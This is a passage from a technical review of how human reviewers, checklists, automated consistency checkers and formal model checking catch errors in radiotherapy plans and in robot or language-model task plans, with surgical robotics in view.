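In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues selected 322 of the 4,407 incidents logged at two clinics: the 292 with high potential severity and a random 30 with low severity. They then judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. Physics plan review could have detected 63 percent, and no other single check reached 50 percent. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97 percent, and adding more checks did not help.

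Later papers sometimes cite these numbers as catch rates, but the numbers describe what each check could detect if the reviewer did it properly. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (2020) states that even a perfectly performed physics chart check would be only 60 percent effective. In practice, reviewers also miss some of the errors they could detect. If a review can expose 63 percent of errors and the physicist catches 38 percent of those, the overall catch rate is about 24 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different sets of incidents.

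The 97 percent figure is also hard to apply to surgery, because some of the checks in the best combination happen only after the machine has started delivering the plan. That combination included a pause by the radiation therapists, images of the treatment field, measurements of the radiation leaving the patient during treatment, and a weekly chart check.

### What a second reviewer adds

An obvious response to a leaky review is to add another one. If each review catches a share *r* of all errors, and the reviews fail independently, then *n* reviews catch

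1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If we take Ford and colleagues' figure of 63 percent as an actual catch rate and use it for *r*, the first review misses 37 percent of errors and the second misses 37 percent of those. About 14 percent of errors get past both reviews, so together the reviews catch about 86 percent.

Now suppose that a fifth of all errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because nothing on the screen reveals them. A reviewer who catches 63 percent overall must then be catching 63/80, or about 79 percent, of the visible ones. Two such reviewers catch about 95 percent of the visible errors, which is only 76 percent of the total. In general, with an invisible share *h*, the catch rate is

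(1 − *h*) × [1 − (1 − *r*/(1 − *h*))ⁿ].

| Number of reviews | Caught if every error is visible | Caught if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 79.8% |

The right-hand column never exceeds 80 percent, no matter how many reviews a hospital adds. Both columns show the same result for a single review, so a hospital that measures only one reviewer's overall catch rate can't tell which column describes its situation.

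The share of errors that reviewers can't detect depends on which checks they do. In the near misses that Gopan and colleagues studied, 49 percent were undetectable at the physics review, so extra physicists doing the same review could not have caught more than 51 percent. In a smaller set of 81 incidents from an international database, the undetectable share was 19 percent. When Ford and colleagues considered all 15 checks together, it fell to 3 percent. Unlike repeating the same check, adding different kinds of check can make more errors detectable. But all these estimates come from errors that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate the undetectable share.

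Even for visible errors, assuming that reviewers work independently tends to overstate how many errors they catch together, because reviewers with the same training and the same screen tend to miss the same things. In the mock charts, a second independent physicist would raise the catch rate for a misplaced isocenter from 38 to about 62 percent, but would probably raise the rate for the wrong CT scan very little. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the plan may also look less carefully.

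### Errors that the reviewer has no good way to see

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on automated plans, is a good example of missing information. It used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a system intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The RPA draws the outlines and creates the treatment plan automatically, but a person still has to enter the prescribed dose and the margin, which is extra width around the target to allow for movement and imprecise positioning. The target plus its margin is called the planning target volume (PTV).

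The team generated plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and entered wrong data for five of them. According to the paper's list of plans, two had a prescription of 66 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 60. Four had a margin of 3 mm in every direction, when the department's directive required 4 to 6 mm. One plan had both errors.

Each plan met its dose goals for the target it was given, but the narrow margins had made that target too small. The median dose reaching at least 98 percent of the prostate volume was 59.0 gray for the target on the screen but 56.2 for the correct target, below the required 57. Hu's oversized outline could mislead a surgeon in the same way.

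Five physicists with three months to ten years of experience reviewed the plans in a commercial planning system. They had the directive and each patient's prescription. They did not have the request form containing the typed margin, because Court and colleagues assumed that reviewers in practice may not look at it.

The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The paper gives an overall catch rate of 80 percent, but its details are slightly inconsistent. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first batch of ten plans, and three did so in the second. The list of plans has one wrong prescription per batch, which would make the rate 70 percent, but the results section has two in the second batch.

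Two of the five physicists never commented on a margin and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct margins. The reported percentages imply that they wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Of the 43 flags these three raised in total, 12 were right.

A much smaller proportion of flags would be correct in a real clinic, where errors are rarer. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, and reviewers flagged correct plans as often as these three did, only about one flag in 65 would point to a real error. A department would have to spend a great deal of time following up false flags to get the benefit of the check.

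The false alarms came from how the physicists checked the margins. Two measured them by hand, which is difficult on a curved three-dimensional shape. The other recreated them in the planning system, which expands an outline slightly differently from the program the RPA uses, so correct margins could look wrong. Anyone who rechecks a surgical robot's geometry with separate software will face the same problem and will need to decide in advance how much disagreement to tolerate. Court and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to expect agreement within 1 mm for radiotherapy margins.

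The experiment had no comparison group with the request form, so it can't show how many errors the form would have exposed. Earlier hazard tests of the RPA suggest that having the right document helps, provided that people can read it easily. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors at three approval steps without telling the participants that there might be any:

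- Four radiation oncology residents compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions. Two forms contained errors, and the residents caught 75 percent of them. Half of the residents missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form showed in a dense list.
- Five radiation therapists reviewed 15 CT scans, three of them with errors. Four therapists caught all three. The fifth described every error aloud but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans anyway. The paper's table gives an average of 87 percent, and its abstract gives 83.
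- Physicists reviewed the target outlines. The first one caught one error of two, but a software bug then forced the team to restart with fewer plans and a single error, a target outline with slices missing. Every physicist missed it.

The physicists who missed the gap in the outline rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5. The therapist who noticed the error in the scans but approved them by pressing the wrong button gave a 5. A hospital therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review worked.

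### Automation bias and plausible plans

Reviewers sometimes accept a faulty plan even when they have the information needed to find the error. Automation bias is easiest to demonstrate when people form their own opinion before they see the machine's. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of computer-aided diagnosis in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. Counting such reversals would miss some automation bias with a machine like HYDROS, which can place its landmarks before the surgeon has decided where they belong.

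*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 248 people worked with a language model assistant that planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and then carried them out in a simulation. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is now old. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Only some participants could edit the plans.

The clearest results come from the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. Only 3 to 21 percent of them, depending on the task and group, distrusted a flawed plan. Averaged across tasks, about 87 percent trusted the flawed plans and about the same share trusted the correct ones, so their approval was almost useless for telling good plans from bad.

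That comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because He and colleagues asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and two of the flawed plans often did. The assistant completed the credit card task correctly at least 72 percent of the time, for example. The currency task is a cleaner test because its plan failed every time without edits. The plan put two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 80 to 89 percent of people trusted the plan.

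A surgical plan could contain the same kind of flaw. A step labeled "clip and cut the duct" is easy for a surgeon to read, but a robot that performs one action per step would do only half of it. A clinician may miss the problem because they may not know how the robot interprets a step.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task only from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, and people also damaged plans that had been correct. On a task about setting alarms, the success rate was 89 to 95 percent without editing and 75 to 82 percent with it. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

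He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked, since they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. This seems likely, but they didn't show anyone the same plans with a human author's name on them, so they couldn't separate trust in machines from trust in tidy writing. Their participants were members of the public who earned a five-pence bonus for a high-quality plan. A surgeon knows far more and has far more reason to be careful. In the radiotherapy experiments, though, trained professionals missed errors in their own field.

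### Too many plans, too little time

In the Court experiment and the hazard tests, reviewers could work through each case individually. Peer review is often much faster. Many radiotherapy departments hold a weekly meeting, called chart rounds, where physicians review each other's plans. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, inserted plans with simulated errors at random into these meetings. The physicians detected 55 percent of the plans with clinically significant problems.

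According to *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), an editorial on the experiment, the group reviewed about 48 cases in an hour, or one every 75 seconds. It detected 75 percent of the problem plans in the first half hour and 25 percent in the last.

This evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Some reviewers left before the end, so fewer people reviewed the later plans, and those who did were more tired. Most of the planted errors were in palliative cases, which physicians may have thought needed less careful review. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to give comparable reviewers the same plans with different time limits.

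More recent work confirms that reviewers are short of time but does not measure how this affects the number of errors they catch. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, from 2025, cites an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan in peer review, rising to seven if a case needs discussion. Zhang, Bayley and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing peer review rounds in radiation oncology*, still list time constraints among the main obstacles. In the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, people felt more rushed when they had a plan to edit, but the experiment did not vary how much time they had.

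An operating room may have only one plan to review, but with the patient under anesthesia the pressure can be just as real.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The checklist has the best evidence of any remedy for automated plans. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists each reviewed ten RPA plans, five of them with errors. Together they caught 27 of 40 errors (68 percent). Two weeks later they reviewed ten different plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88 percent). The gain was largest for plans whose overall dose was too high or too low. Physicists caught 25 percent of these errors without the checklist and 75 percent with it.

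Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone used the checklist in the second round. To address this, the team ran a follow-up in which it randomly assigned medical physics residents to work with or without the checklist, which it had cut to 18 items because most of the physicists found it too long. The residents caught 53 percent of errors without the checklist and 70 percent with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors caught out of five for the group without the checklist, which implies a rate closer to 58 percent than 53.

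Another reason to treat the checklist results as a best case is that Nealon and colleagues used the same risk analysis to write the checklist and to choose the physicists' planted errors. The trial therefore shows that a checklist can help people find the errors it was designed for, but not what happens with errors nobody anticipated. A reviewer with a long checklist may be less inclined to look beyond it. Even with the checklist, only 17 percent of the residents noticed when the dose failed to cover the intended target, compared with none without it. Among the physicists, the rates were 100 percent with the checklist and 50 percent without it.

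Redesigning the screen may work even better for some errors. After residents in the hazard tests complained about the dense list of lymph nodes, the team changed how the form displayed the prescription. Five new residents then caught 10 out of 10 planted errors, compared with 6 out of 8 before the change. Luck could explain the difference, but the change was easy to make and fixed a problem that users had identified.

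Simply adding information to the screen was less successful. Court and colleagues added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the target's name in half of the plans in their experiment. The name therefore identified nonstandard margins, but the two physicists who ignored margins still passed targets labeled "NonStandardMargin". The reviewers apparently didn't expect to find margin information there. The team then added a reference outline 5 mm outside the original target and asked for another review of the first ten plans. False alarms did not decrease. One physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them, but only after learning that margins were an issue.

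Reviewers seem to catch many more errors when they expect to find them. As more physicians at Talcott and colleagues' chart rounds learned about the experiment, the detection rate rose from 33 percent in the first five weeks to 73 percent in the last four. That improvement is larger than either checklist produced, though other things may have changed over those weeks. Talcott and colleagues suggest shorter meetings that routinely include planted errors. Johnson and colleagues recommend simulated errors for training physicists, though a benefit in training does not show that physicists catch more errors in the clinic. A surgical department could plant errors in simulated cases, with a safeguard to keep every test plan from reaching a robot.

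Prompts that make people think about a plan have produced a more confusing result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people language-model plans for writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed."

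People who identified an assumption accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group, apparently the opposite of the first result. The adjusted results also reverse the order of all four groups and which tasks were harder, so the statistical model may have been predicting wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the adjusted results would support the assumption prompt. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is a weak basis for adding such a prompt to a surgeon's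 screen.

Chera and colleagues propose holding peer review earlier, after the physicians have outlined the target but before anyone makes the treatment plan, when changes are still easy. At one of their institutions, reviewers asked for changes in 28 percent of nearly 12,000 cases over five years. This rate is as ambiguous as the rate of surgeons' edits to an implant position, and it doesn't measure how many errors the early reviewers missed. The argument for early review is still persuasive, and it also applies to Hu's system, where the surgeon could confirm the tumor outline before the software draws any paths.

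Preventing the error may be more effective than trying to catch it later. Court and colleagues are changing the RPA to let each hospital set default margins and to immediately warn anyone who departs from them that such errors are hard to catch later. They expect this to work better than training or a warning in the manual, and their earlier trial gives some support for this. Only 60 percent of the physicists and 29 percent of the residents in the checklist studies had gone through all the training materials. Software can check for some mistakes, such as a mistyped patient number or a missing image slice. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (Lack, Liang and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a program that scans a department's planning files every night.

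## Automated consistency checks

A program is a good candidate for the routine part of a review because it can repeat the same test on every plan without errors from fatigue or haste. But it can only test a plan against what an engineer has written down, which must describe the robot's actions, the starting situation and the intended result.

### What makes a plan valid

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, define a planning problem as

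*P* = (*D*, *s*₀, *G*, *S*).

*D* is the planning domain, the library of actions with their preconditions and effects. *s*₀ is the initial state, *G* is the goal, and *S* is an optional set of safety constraints. A plan of *n* actions takes the model through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state before it, every state along the way satisfies *S*, and *s*ₙ satisfies *G*.

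The checker returns one of three verdicts: "valid", "unsafe" or "safe but not goal". "Unsafe" means a step breaks a precondition or a safety constraint. "Safe but not goal" means the robot could carry out every step but would not reach the goal. If a plan fails, the checker also reports the first failing step and the reason.

In the standard benchmarks that Xu and colleagues use, "unsafe" mostly means that a precondition didn't hold, so a plan that isn't labeled unsafe could still injure a patient. The definition also assumes that every action has its intended effect and that the program knows all the relevant facts. Both assumptions often fail in surgery, where a clip can slip and fat can hide a duct.

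The safety constraints in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) include invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold before a particular kind of action; and abort conditions, which describe dangers that must never arise. For a surgical robot, "the tool is outside the protected zone" could be an invariant, and "clips close the duct on both sides" could be a guard on cutting.

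### The check, step by step

A checker for a simple list of actions works as follows:

1. Parse the plan, and reject it if the text does not follow the required format.
2. Look up every action and parameter in the planning domain, and reject the plan if any of them is unknown.
3. Load the initial state.
4. Test the next action's preconditions, and any guards on it, in the current state. If one fails, stop and report the step.
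5. Apply the action's effects, and test the safety constraints in the new state. Return to step 4 until no actions remain.
6. Test the goal in the final state.

The checker stops at the first failure because all later states depend on the failed step. The plan may therefore contain other errors, so whoever fixes the reported one has to run the whole check again.

Checking preconditions takes little computation because the program goes through the plan only once. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a precondition checker for simulated household robots that has about 250 lines of code and took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small onboard computer. Precondition failures fell from 4.5 percent with a simple language-model planner to 0.27 percent with the full system, but the two systems differ in other ways too. Adding only the checker to the simple planner, which is a better measure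 of the checker's effect, raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by about 11 percentage points.

Checking whether a plan reaches its goal was harder. One automatic goal checker gave reference plans known to work a score of only 8 percent, so Bui and colleagues had two people judge a sample of the results instead. A hospital should run any goal test on plans known to be good before relying on it.

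The procedure above also follows only one run of the plan. If every action in that run succeeds, the procedure never reaches the behavior tree's recovery branches. Tools such as the one described in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) can test rules over all the branches.

### A ring left on its peg

In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) automated a version of a standard training exercise for surgeons. A research version of the da Vinci robot has to put colored rings on pegs of the same color. Some rings start on the wrong peg, and some have to pass from one arm to the other because neither arm can reach both the ring and its peg.

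The action library is small:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a ring | The arm can reach the ring | The arm is at the ring |
| Move to a peg | The arm can reach the peg | The arm is at the peg |
| Move to the center | The arm holds a ring | The arm is at the transfer point |
| Grasp | The arm is at the ring | The arm holds the ring |
| Extract | The arm holds the ring | The ring is no longer on its old peg |
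| Release | The gripper is closed | The arm no longer holds the ring |

Releasing a ring at the peg of its own color places it on that peg. The rules also bar an arm from grasping with a closed gripper, moving a ring that is on a peg before it is extracted, or placing a ring on an occupied peg.

Suppose the red ring is on a grey peg, the red peg is empty, and one arm, with its gripper open, can reach both. The goal is to have the red ring on the red peg. The proposed plan is to move to the ring, grasp it, move to the red peg and release.

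The first step passes because the arm can reach the ring, and the second passes because the arm is now at the ring with an open gripper. At the third step, the arm can reach the red peg, so the precondition in the table holds. But the ring is still on the grey peg, and the extraction rule forbids moving it. The checker returns "unsafe" and flags the third step.

Inserting "extract" after "grasp" repairs the plan. The precondition of "extract" holds because the arm has the ring, and the action deletes the fact that the ring is on the grey peg. The move is then allowed, the release puts the ring on the red peg, and the goal test passes.

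If the engineer had forgotten the extraction rule, the faulty plan would have passed. The release would have added "red ring on red peg", which is all that the goal requires. Nothing would have deleted "red ring on grey peg", so the final state would have one ring on two pegs. A person would see that this is impossible, but the program needs another rule to detect it, such as that a ring can be on only one peg. Rules against impossible states are worth adding because just one can expose several omissions in the action library.

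### Building the rules into the planner

Ginesi and colleagues used answer set programming instead of writing a plan and then checking it. In this method, an engineer writes down facts and logical rules, and a solver searches for combinations of facts that satisfy all the rules. For planning, each combination includes the action taken at every time step.

One rule lets the solver choose at most one action per time step, from those whose preconditions hold. Other rules give each action's effects. The constraints eliminate candidate plans, including any in which a ring moves while still on a peg. The solver adds time steps until a candidate reaches the goal, so it returns a plan with as few time steps as possible. A camera and the robot's own sensors supply the starting facts. If those facts are right and the solver works properly, it can't return a plan that omits a necessary extraction.

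The team tested three scenarios on the robot. In one, the robot had to take the red ring off a grey peg and pass the yellow ring between its arms. When its first attempt to grasp the yellow ring failed, it made a new plan. In another, rings were blocking the colored pegs, and the solver worked out that the robot had to move one of them to a grey peg first, a step nobody had programmed. In the third, a small change to the "one action per time step" rule let both arms work at the same time.

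Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in these scenarios and 1.78 seconds when all four rings needed a transfer. When the solver also had to optimize the ring order by distance, the four-ring case took 8.64 seconds. These times are acceptable for a training exercise, but an operation involves many more objects and possible actions. The experiments are demonstrations and do not give a success rate over repeated trials. Ginesi and colleagues also report occasional vision errors, which would give the solver false starting facts.

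A separate checker could still catch a bug in the solver. But if it used the same action library, it would miss any errors caused by omissions in that library and approve the faulty plans. A more independent check would need a second library, preferably written by different people working from the medical procedure.

Xu and colleagues check plans while a language model is still reasoning about the problem in text. At up to 20 points, their software asks the model to write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and a checker examines that plan. If the plan is valid, the software stops the model and keeps the plan. If it is unsafe, the software gives the model the reason and lets it continue. If the same error keeps recurring, the software asks for a new approach.

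Tests of the checker used 500 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The largest of the three models tested produced a valid plan for 82.8 percent of the problems on its own and 93.2 percent with the checker. With the checker and up to three complete attempts, the rate reached 98.4 percent. Some of the gain came from keeping valid plans that the model would otherwise have lost. In one set of problems, 84 percent of the largest model's failures came after it had already reached a valid plan.

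The checker helped the smallest model much less, raising its success rate from 10.4 to only 19.6 percent even with repeated attempts. Feedback on errors helps only if the planner can fix them. Fast Downward, a conventional search program, solved all 500 problems, so logical search still seems the safer choice when the action library is complete. The case for a language model is stronger where no such planner is readily available. In one such setting, a simulated household, the checker and repeated attempts raised the middle model's success rate from 20 to 69 percent.

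### Checking generated behavior trees

A behavior tree can be unusable before the robot moves, because a node has the wrong type or an action doesn't exist. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2024), in *BTGenBot*, trained small language models to write trees and tested two of them on nine tasks, from visiting a list of locations to assembling an object at several stations. When the prompt contained no example tree, none of the generated trees passed their validator, mostly because the parameters did not match the expected format.

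When given an example, the model LlamaChat produced a correct tree for four tasks. A static analysis, which examines a tree without executing it, then removed extra parameters, unrecognized actions, and any control nodes that these deletions left empty. This raised LlamaChat's number of correct trees to seven. A second model, CodeLlama, stayed at three because it had misinterpreted the more complex requests, which deleting parts of a tree cannot fix. Both models failed the multi-station assembly and a task in which a robotic arm had to look at an object, work out how to grasp it, and move it. The validator could judge only tasks with a known solution.

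Deleting unknown actions helped here because the models had added steps that the tasks did not need, but it could be dangerous in surgery. If a plan included "confirm that the clip is closed" and the robot had no such action, deleting it would leave a well-formed tree without the safety step. A surgical checker should instead reject the plan and report the unknown action.

The later system in *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) does reject such trees. One validator compares each tree with a fixed list of node types and actions, and has the model write a new tree if anything is malformed or unknown. A second validator can replace part of the tree if an action fails during execution. With both validators and no example in the prompt, all 52 test trees were well formed and used only real actions, but only 47 achieved their task in simulation. Without the validators, 44 did.

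On the 16 hardest tasks, the score was 12 with or without the validators. Three experts voted on whether each tree matched its request, and 49 trees did, again with or without the validators. So even with the validators, at least two trees that looked right to the experts failed. Adding one example to the prompt raised the number of successful trees to 51.

Some developers try to prevent malformed trees instead of rejecting them. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), the prompt restricts the planner to a fixed set of nodes, and the resulting trees load into the robot's software without correction. Parsing every tree would still be sensible, since a language model can fail to follow its prompt.

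### Automatic checks of radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy departments have used automatic checks on real patients' treatment plans for years. These programs mostly test whether the parts of a plan agree with each other and with the machine's limits, without simulating a sequence of actions.

Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020), in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, describe a program that tests 27 items, including whether the beams share an isocenter, whether the table could collide with the machine, and whether any outline lies outside the region where the software calculates dose. APIC began with 15 items and grew as their department discovered new errors. For example, the department found that a planner could accidentally change the units of the threshold that separates the patient's body from air, so it added a test for that error.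 Planners have to run APIC before they prepare the plan report, and a physicist returns any plan that lacks the results.

Reported planning errors fell from 3.4 percent of plans in the two years before APIC to 1.5 percent in the four years after. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. This is encouraging, but the counts come from voluntary reports, and the department was also using checklists and standardizing its documents. The error rate had already fallen from 3.8 to 3.1 percent in the year before APIC.

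The rules also need maintenance. In 2017 the department replaced five of its six treatment machines, and reported errors rose from 18 to 46. They fell to 33 the next year, after the team added tests for the new machines and workflow. A surgical department that bought new instruments would likewise need to revise its action library.

The University of Michigan released its Plan-Checker Tool in February 2015. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the tool automated 19 of the 33 items on the physicists' checklist. Before the release, the team tested it on more than 100 plans with an average of 11 planted errors each, then compared its results with manual checks of more than 100 clinical plans. The automatic checks took 2.6 seconds per plan, compared with 258 seconds by hand.

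In the six months after the release, treatments delayed by planning or record errors fell from 121 to 48. The tool probably does not explain the whole drop, because the clinic introduced a new checklist for radiation therapists two months into that period. During their reviews, physicists also found 67 percent fewer errors in reference doses (the values used to track how much radiation the patient has received). Errors involving bolus, a material placed on the skin to raise the dose near the surface, fell by more than 70 percent.

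Prescription errors remained common in the physicists' reviews. Someone has to copy the prescription by hand into the electronic record after the planning staff have run the tool, so their check can't catch copying mistakes. The physicist runs the tool again later, which probably explains why these errors rarely reached the treatment room. Delays due to prescriptions fell from 18 to one.

The timing problem applies to any plan that can change after a check. Michigan did not require staff to rerun the tool after minor revisions, and the tool missed errors that those revisions introduced. In Hu's system, an earlier check would no longer apply once a failure forced the planner to generate a new path. Checking a list of actions takes so little time that a robot could repeat the check after every change.

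A program can also check a plan only against records it can read. APIC is not connected to the department's electronic treatment record, so it can't detect that a plan delivers 8 gray when the record prescribes 7. Xia and colleagues leave that error to a checklist. They list a plan built on the wrong CT scan as an error that APIC can detect, but none of APIC's 27 items compares scans. The program prints the scan's date and time in its report, and the physicist's checklist includes comparing that date with the date of the planning appointment.

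### Valid plans that are wrong for the patient

A plan without a bolus can pass a consistency check and still give too little dose near the skin. Michigan's tool can report that a plan has no bolus, but it can't determine whether the patient needs one. Two of the delays after the tool's release happened because someone had not read the bolus status it displayed.

In the same way, a checker that works correctly can pass a faulty task plan if it is given a false description of the table. In the ring example, suppose the camera fails to detect that the red ring is on the grey peg. That fact is then missing from the initial state, so no step violates the extraction rule and the original four-step plan passes every test.

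A surgical plan might be to expose the cystic duct, identify it, clip it on both sides of the cutting point, pick up the scissors and cut. A careful engineer would make "duct identified" a precondition of cutting. But the action library defines the effect of "identify the duct" as "duct identified", so any plan that includes this step satisfies the precondition, even if a grounding error will lead the robot to the common bile duct.

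Xu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, which does not cover grounding errors, omissions from the model, or failures of perception and physical execution. Bui and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried their checker on 305 tasks from another group's benchmark. The checker removed redundant steps and made smaller models' plans more executable, but the share of correct plans didn't change.

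Missing rules are hard to find because nobody knows to look for them. Obi and colleagues tested two rule-based systems on a set of robot commands, 100 of which were unsafe. One system authorized 26 of the unsafe commands and the other 39. A typical problem was a request to bring a bottle to someone in the bedroom. The request broke no rule, but it was unsafe because it didn't specify what the bottle contained.

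Their own system authorized none of the 100. It uses a language model to look for hazards and missing information, then fixed rules determine whether it proceeds, asks a person or refuses. But the result is weak evidence about checks of finished plans, because the same researchers designed both the system and the benchmark, and the experiment screened commands before any plan existed. *VerifyLLM* (2025) does check plans, using formal rules and a language model's common-sense judgment. That judgment might catch an omission that no engineer anticipated, but it gives no guarantee.

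Two records can also agree when both are wrong. If someone had entered the wrong prescription from Court and colleagues' experiment, 66 gray, in both the plan and the electronic record, a program comparing the two would have found a perfect match. Xia and colleagues also note that the overall quality of a plan, especially the three-dimensional dose distribution, still depends on human review.

A checker could at least make that review easier by listing the facts it assumes. It can record every precondition met by the initial state rather than by an earlier step, along with every condition that must be false. For the four-step ring plan, the list would include "the red ring is not on a peg", and anyone looking at the table could see that this was wrong. The list for the surgical plan would also need an entry for each identification the robot must get right, so that a surgeon could ask to confirm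 the duct before the robot cuts it.

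## Formal verification of plan structure

The consistency check in the ring exercise followed one run of a plan, in which every action succeeded. A branching plan has many possible runs, one for each combination of successes and failures. In the tumor-residue tree, the main branch can fail while the robot prepares its 3D model, generates paths, waits for the surgeon, executes a path or checks the result. If the Recovery node allows three retries, there are 156 ways to finish successfully and 625 ways to fail all four passes, even if recovery never fails. With ten retries, the total is about 61 million runs.

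Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every possible run of a model satisfies its specification, the written rules and goals for the plan. Work on plan structure mostly uses model checking, in which a program searches all the states of the model and returns a counterexample, a run that violates the specification, if there is one. The search is feasible because millions of runs can pass through the same few states.

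### Rules about order in time

Many safety rules for a surgical plan concern order, such as "no cutting before approval." Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Its most common form in this work, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a single run as a sequence of moments. Four operators are enough for most rules about a task plan:

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* | always | *p* holds at every moment from now on |
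| F *p* | eventually | *p* holds now or at some later moment |
| *p* U *q* | until | *q* happens at some point, and *p* holds at every moment before it |
| *p* W *q* | weak until | the same, except that *q* may never happen, in which case *p* holds forever |

The difference between U and W matters in surgery. The rule "¬cut U clipped", where ¬ means "not", forbids cutting before the clips are on and also requires that they eventually be applied. If the surgeon sensibly abandons the operation before clipping, the run breaks the rule. "¬cut W clipped" also forbids cutting before the clips are on, but it allows the surgeon to stop without applying them.

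The authorization rule for the tumor-residue tree is "after paths are generated, no ablation until the surgeon authorizes," where ablation means removing the residue. In LTL it becomes

G(generate → (¬execute W authorize)).

The arrow means "if … then." The part in the inner parentheses forbids execution until there is an authorization, and the G applies this rule every time the software generates paths, including after a failure.

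LTL can't express every useful rule. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two symbols, A for "on every possible continuation" and E for "on at least one." Serbinowska and colleagues show the difference with a simulated drone that picks a direction at random. The drone might never reach its goal, because it could fly north and south forever, but reaching the goal is still possible from wherever it is. Mönnich (2012) gives a similar rule that CTL can express and LTL can't, that the system can return to its starting state from every state, in *Ein Steuersystem für die telemanipulierte und autonome robotergestützte Chirurgie*, a German dissertation on control software for surgical robots. For a surgical robot, one might require that it can always reach a safe, withdrawn position, written AG EF withdrawn.

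### From a tree to a set of states

A model checker needs the tree in the form of states and transitions. Mönnich gives the standard definition of such a model,

*M* = (*S*, *I*, *R*, *L*),

where *S* is a finite set of states, *I* contains the possible starting states, *R* lists which state can follow which, and *L* labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

For a behavior tree, a state records which leaf is active and what is on the blackboard. The leaves' return values determine the transitions. For example, if a leaf inside a Sequence succeeds, the next leaf becomes active. When an outcome is unpredictable, such as the surgeon's choice, the model includes a transition for each possibility and the checker explores all of them. The checker doesn't use probabilities, so it treats rare failures the same as common ones.

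The authorization rule needs very little of the detail in Hu's tree. This simplified model treats all the patches of residue as one batch and has nine states:

| State | What happens | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | The robot scans the cavity, builds the 3D model and outlines the residue | generate, reset |
| generate | The planners write new paths | wait, reset |
| wait | The select leaf waits for the surgeon | authorize, reset |
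| authorize | The surgeon selects a path | execute |
| execute | The robot follows the selected path | check, reset |
| check | The robot looks for remaining residue | done, reset |
| reset | The software clears the paths and the robot returns to a safe region | prepare, stopped |
| done | The procedure has succeeded | none |
| stopped | The procedure has failed | none |

Every run starts in "prepare." Most working states can last for many ticks, so each of these has a transition back to itself.

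The model has separate states for "wait" and "authorize" because, if one label covered both, the path would count as authorized under the rule as soon as the question appeared on the screen, before the surgeon had answered.

The model also leaves out the retry counter, so it allows any number of retries. It therefore includes every run the real tree can have, plus some it can't. If no run of the model breaks the rule, no run of the tree does either.

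### Why the original tree passes

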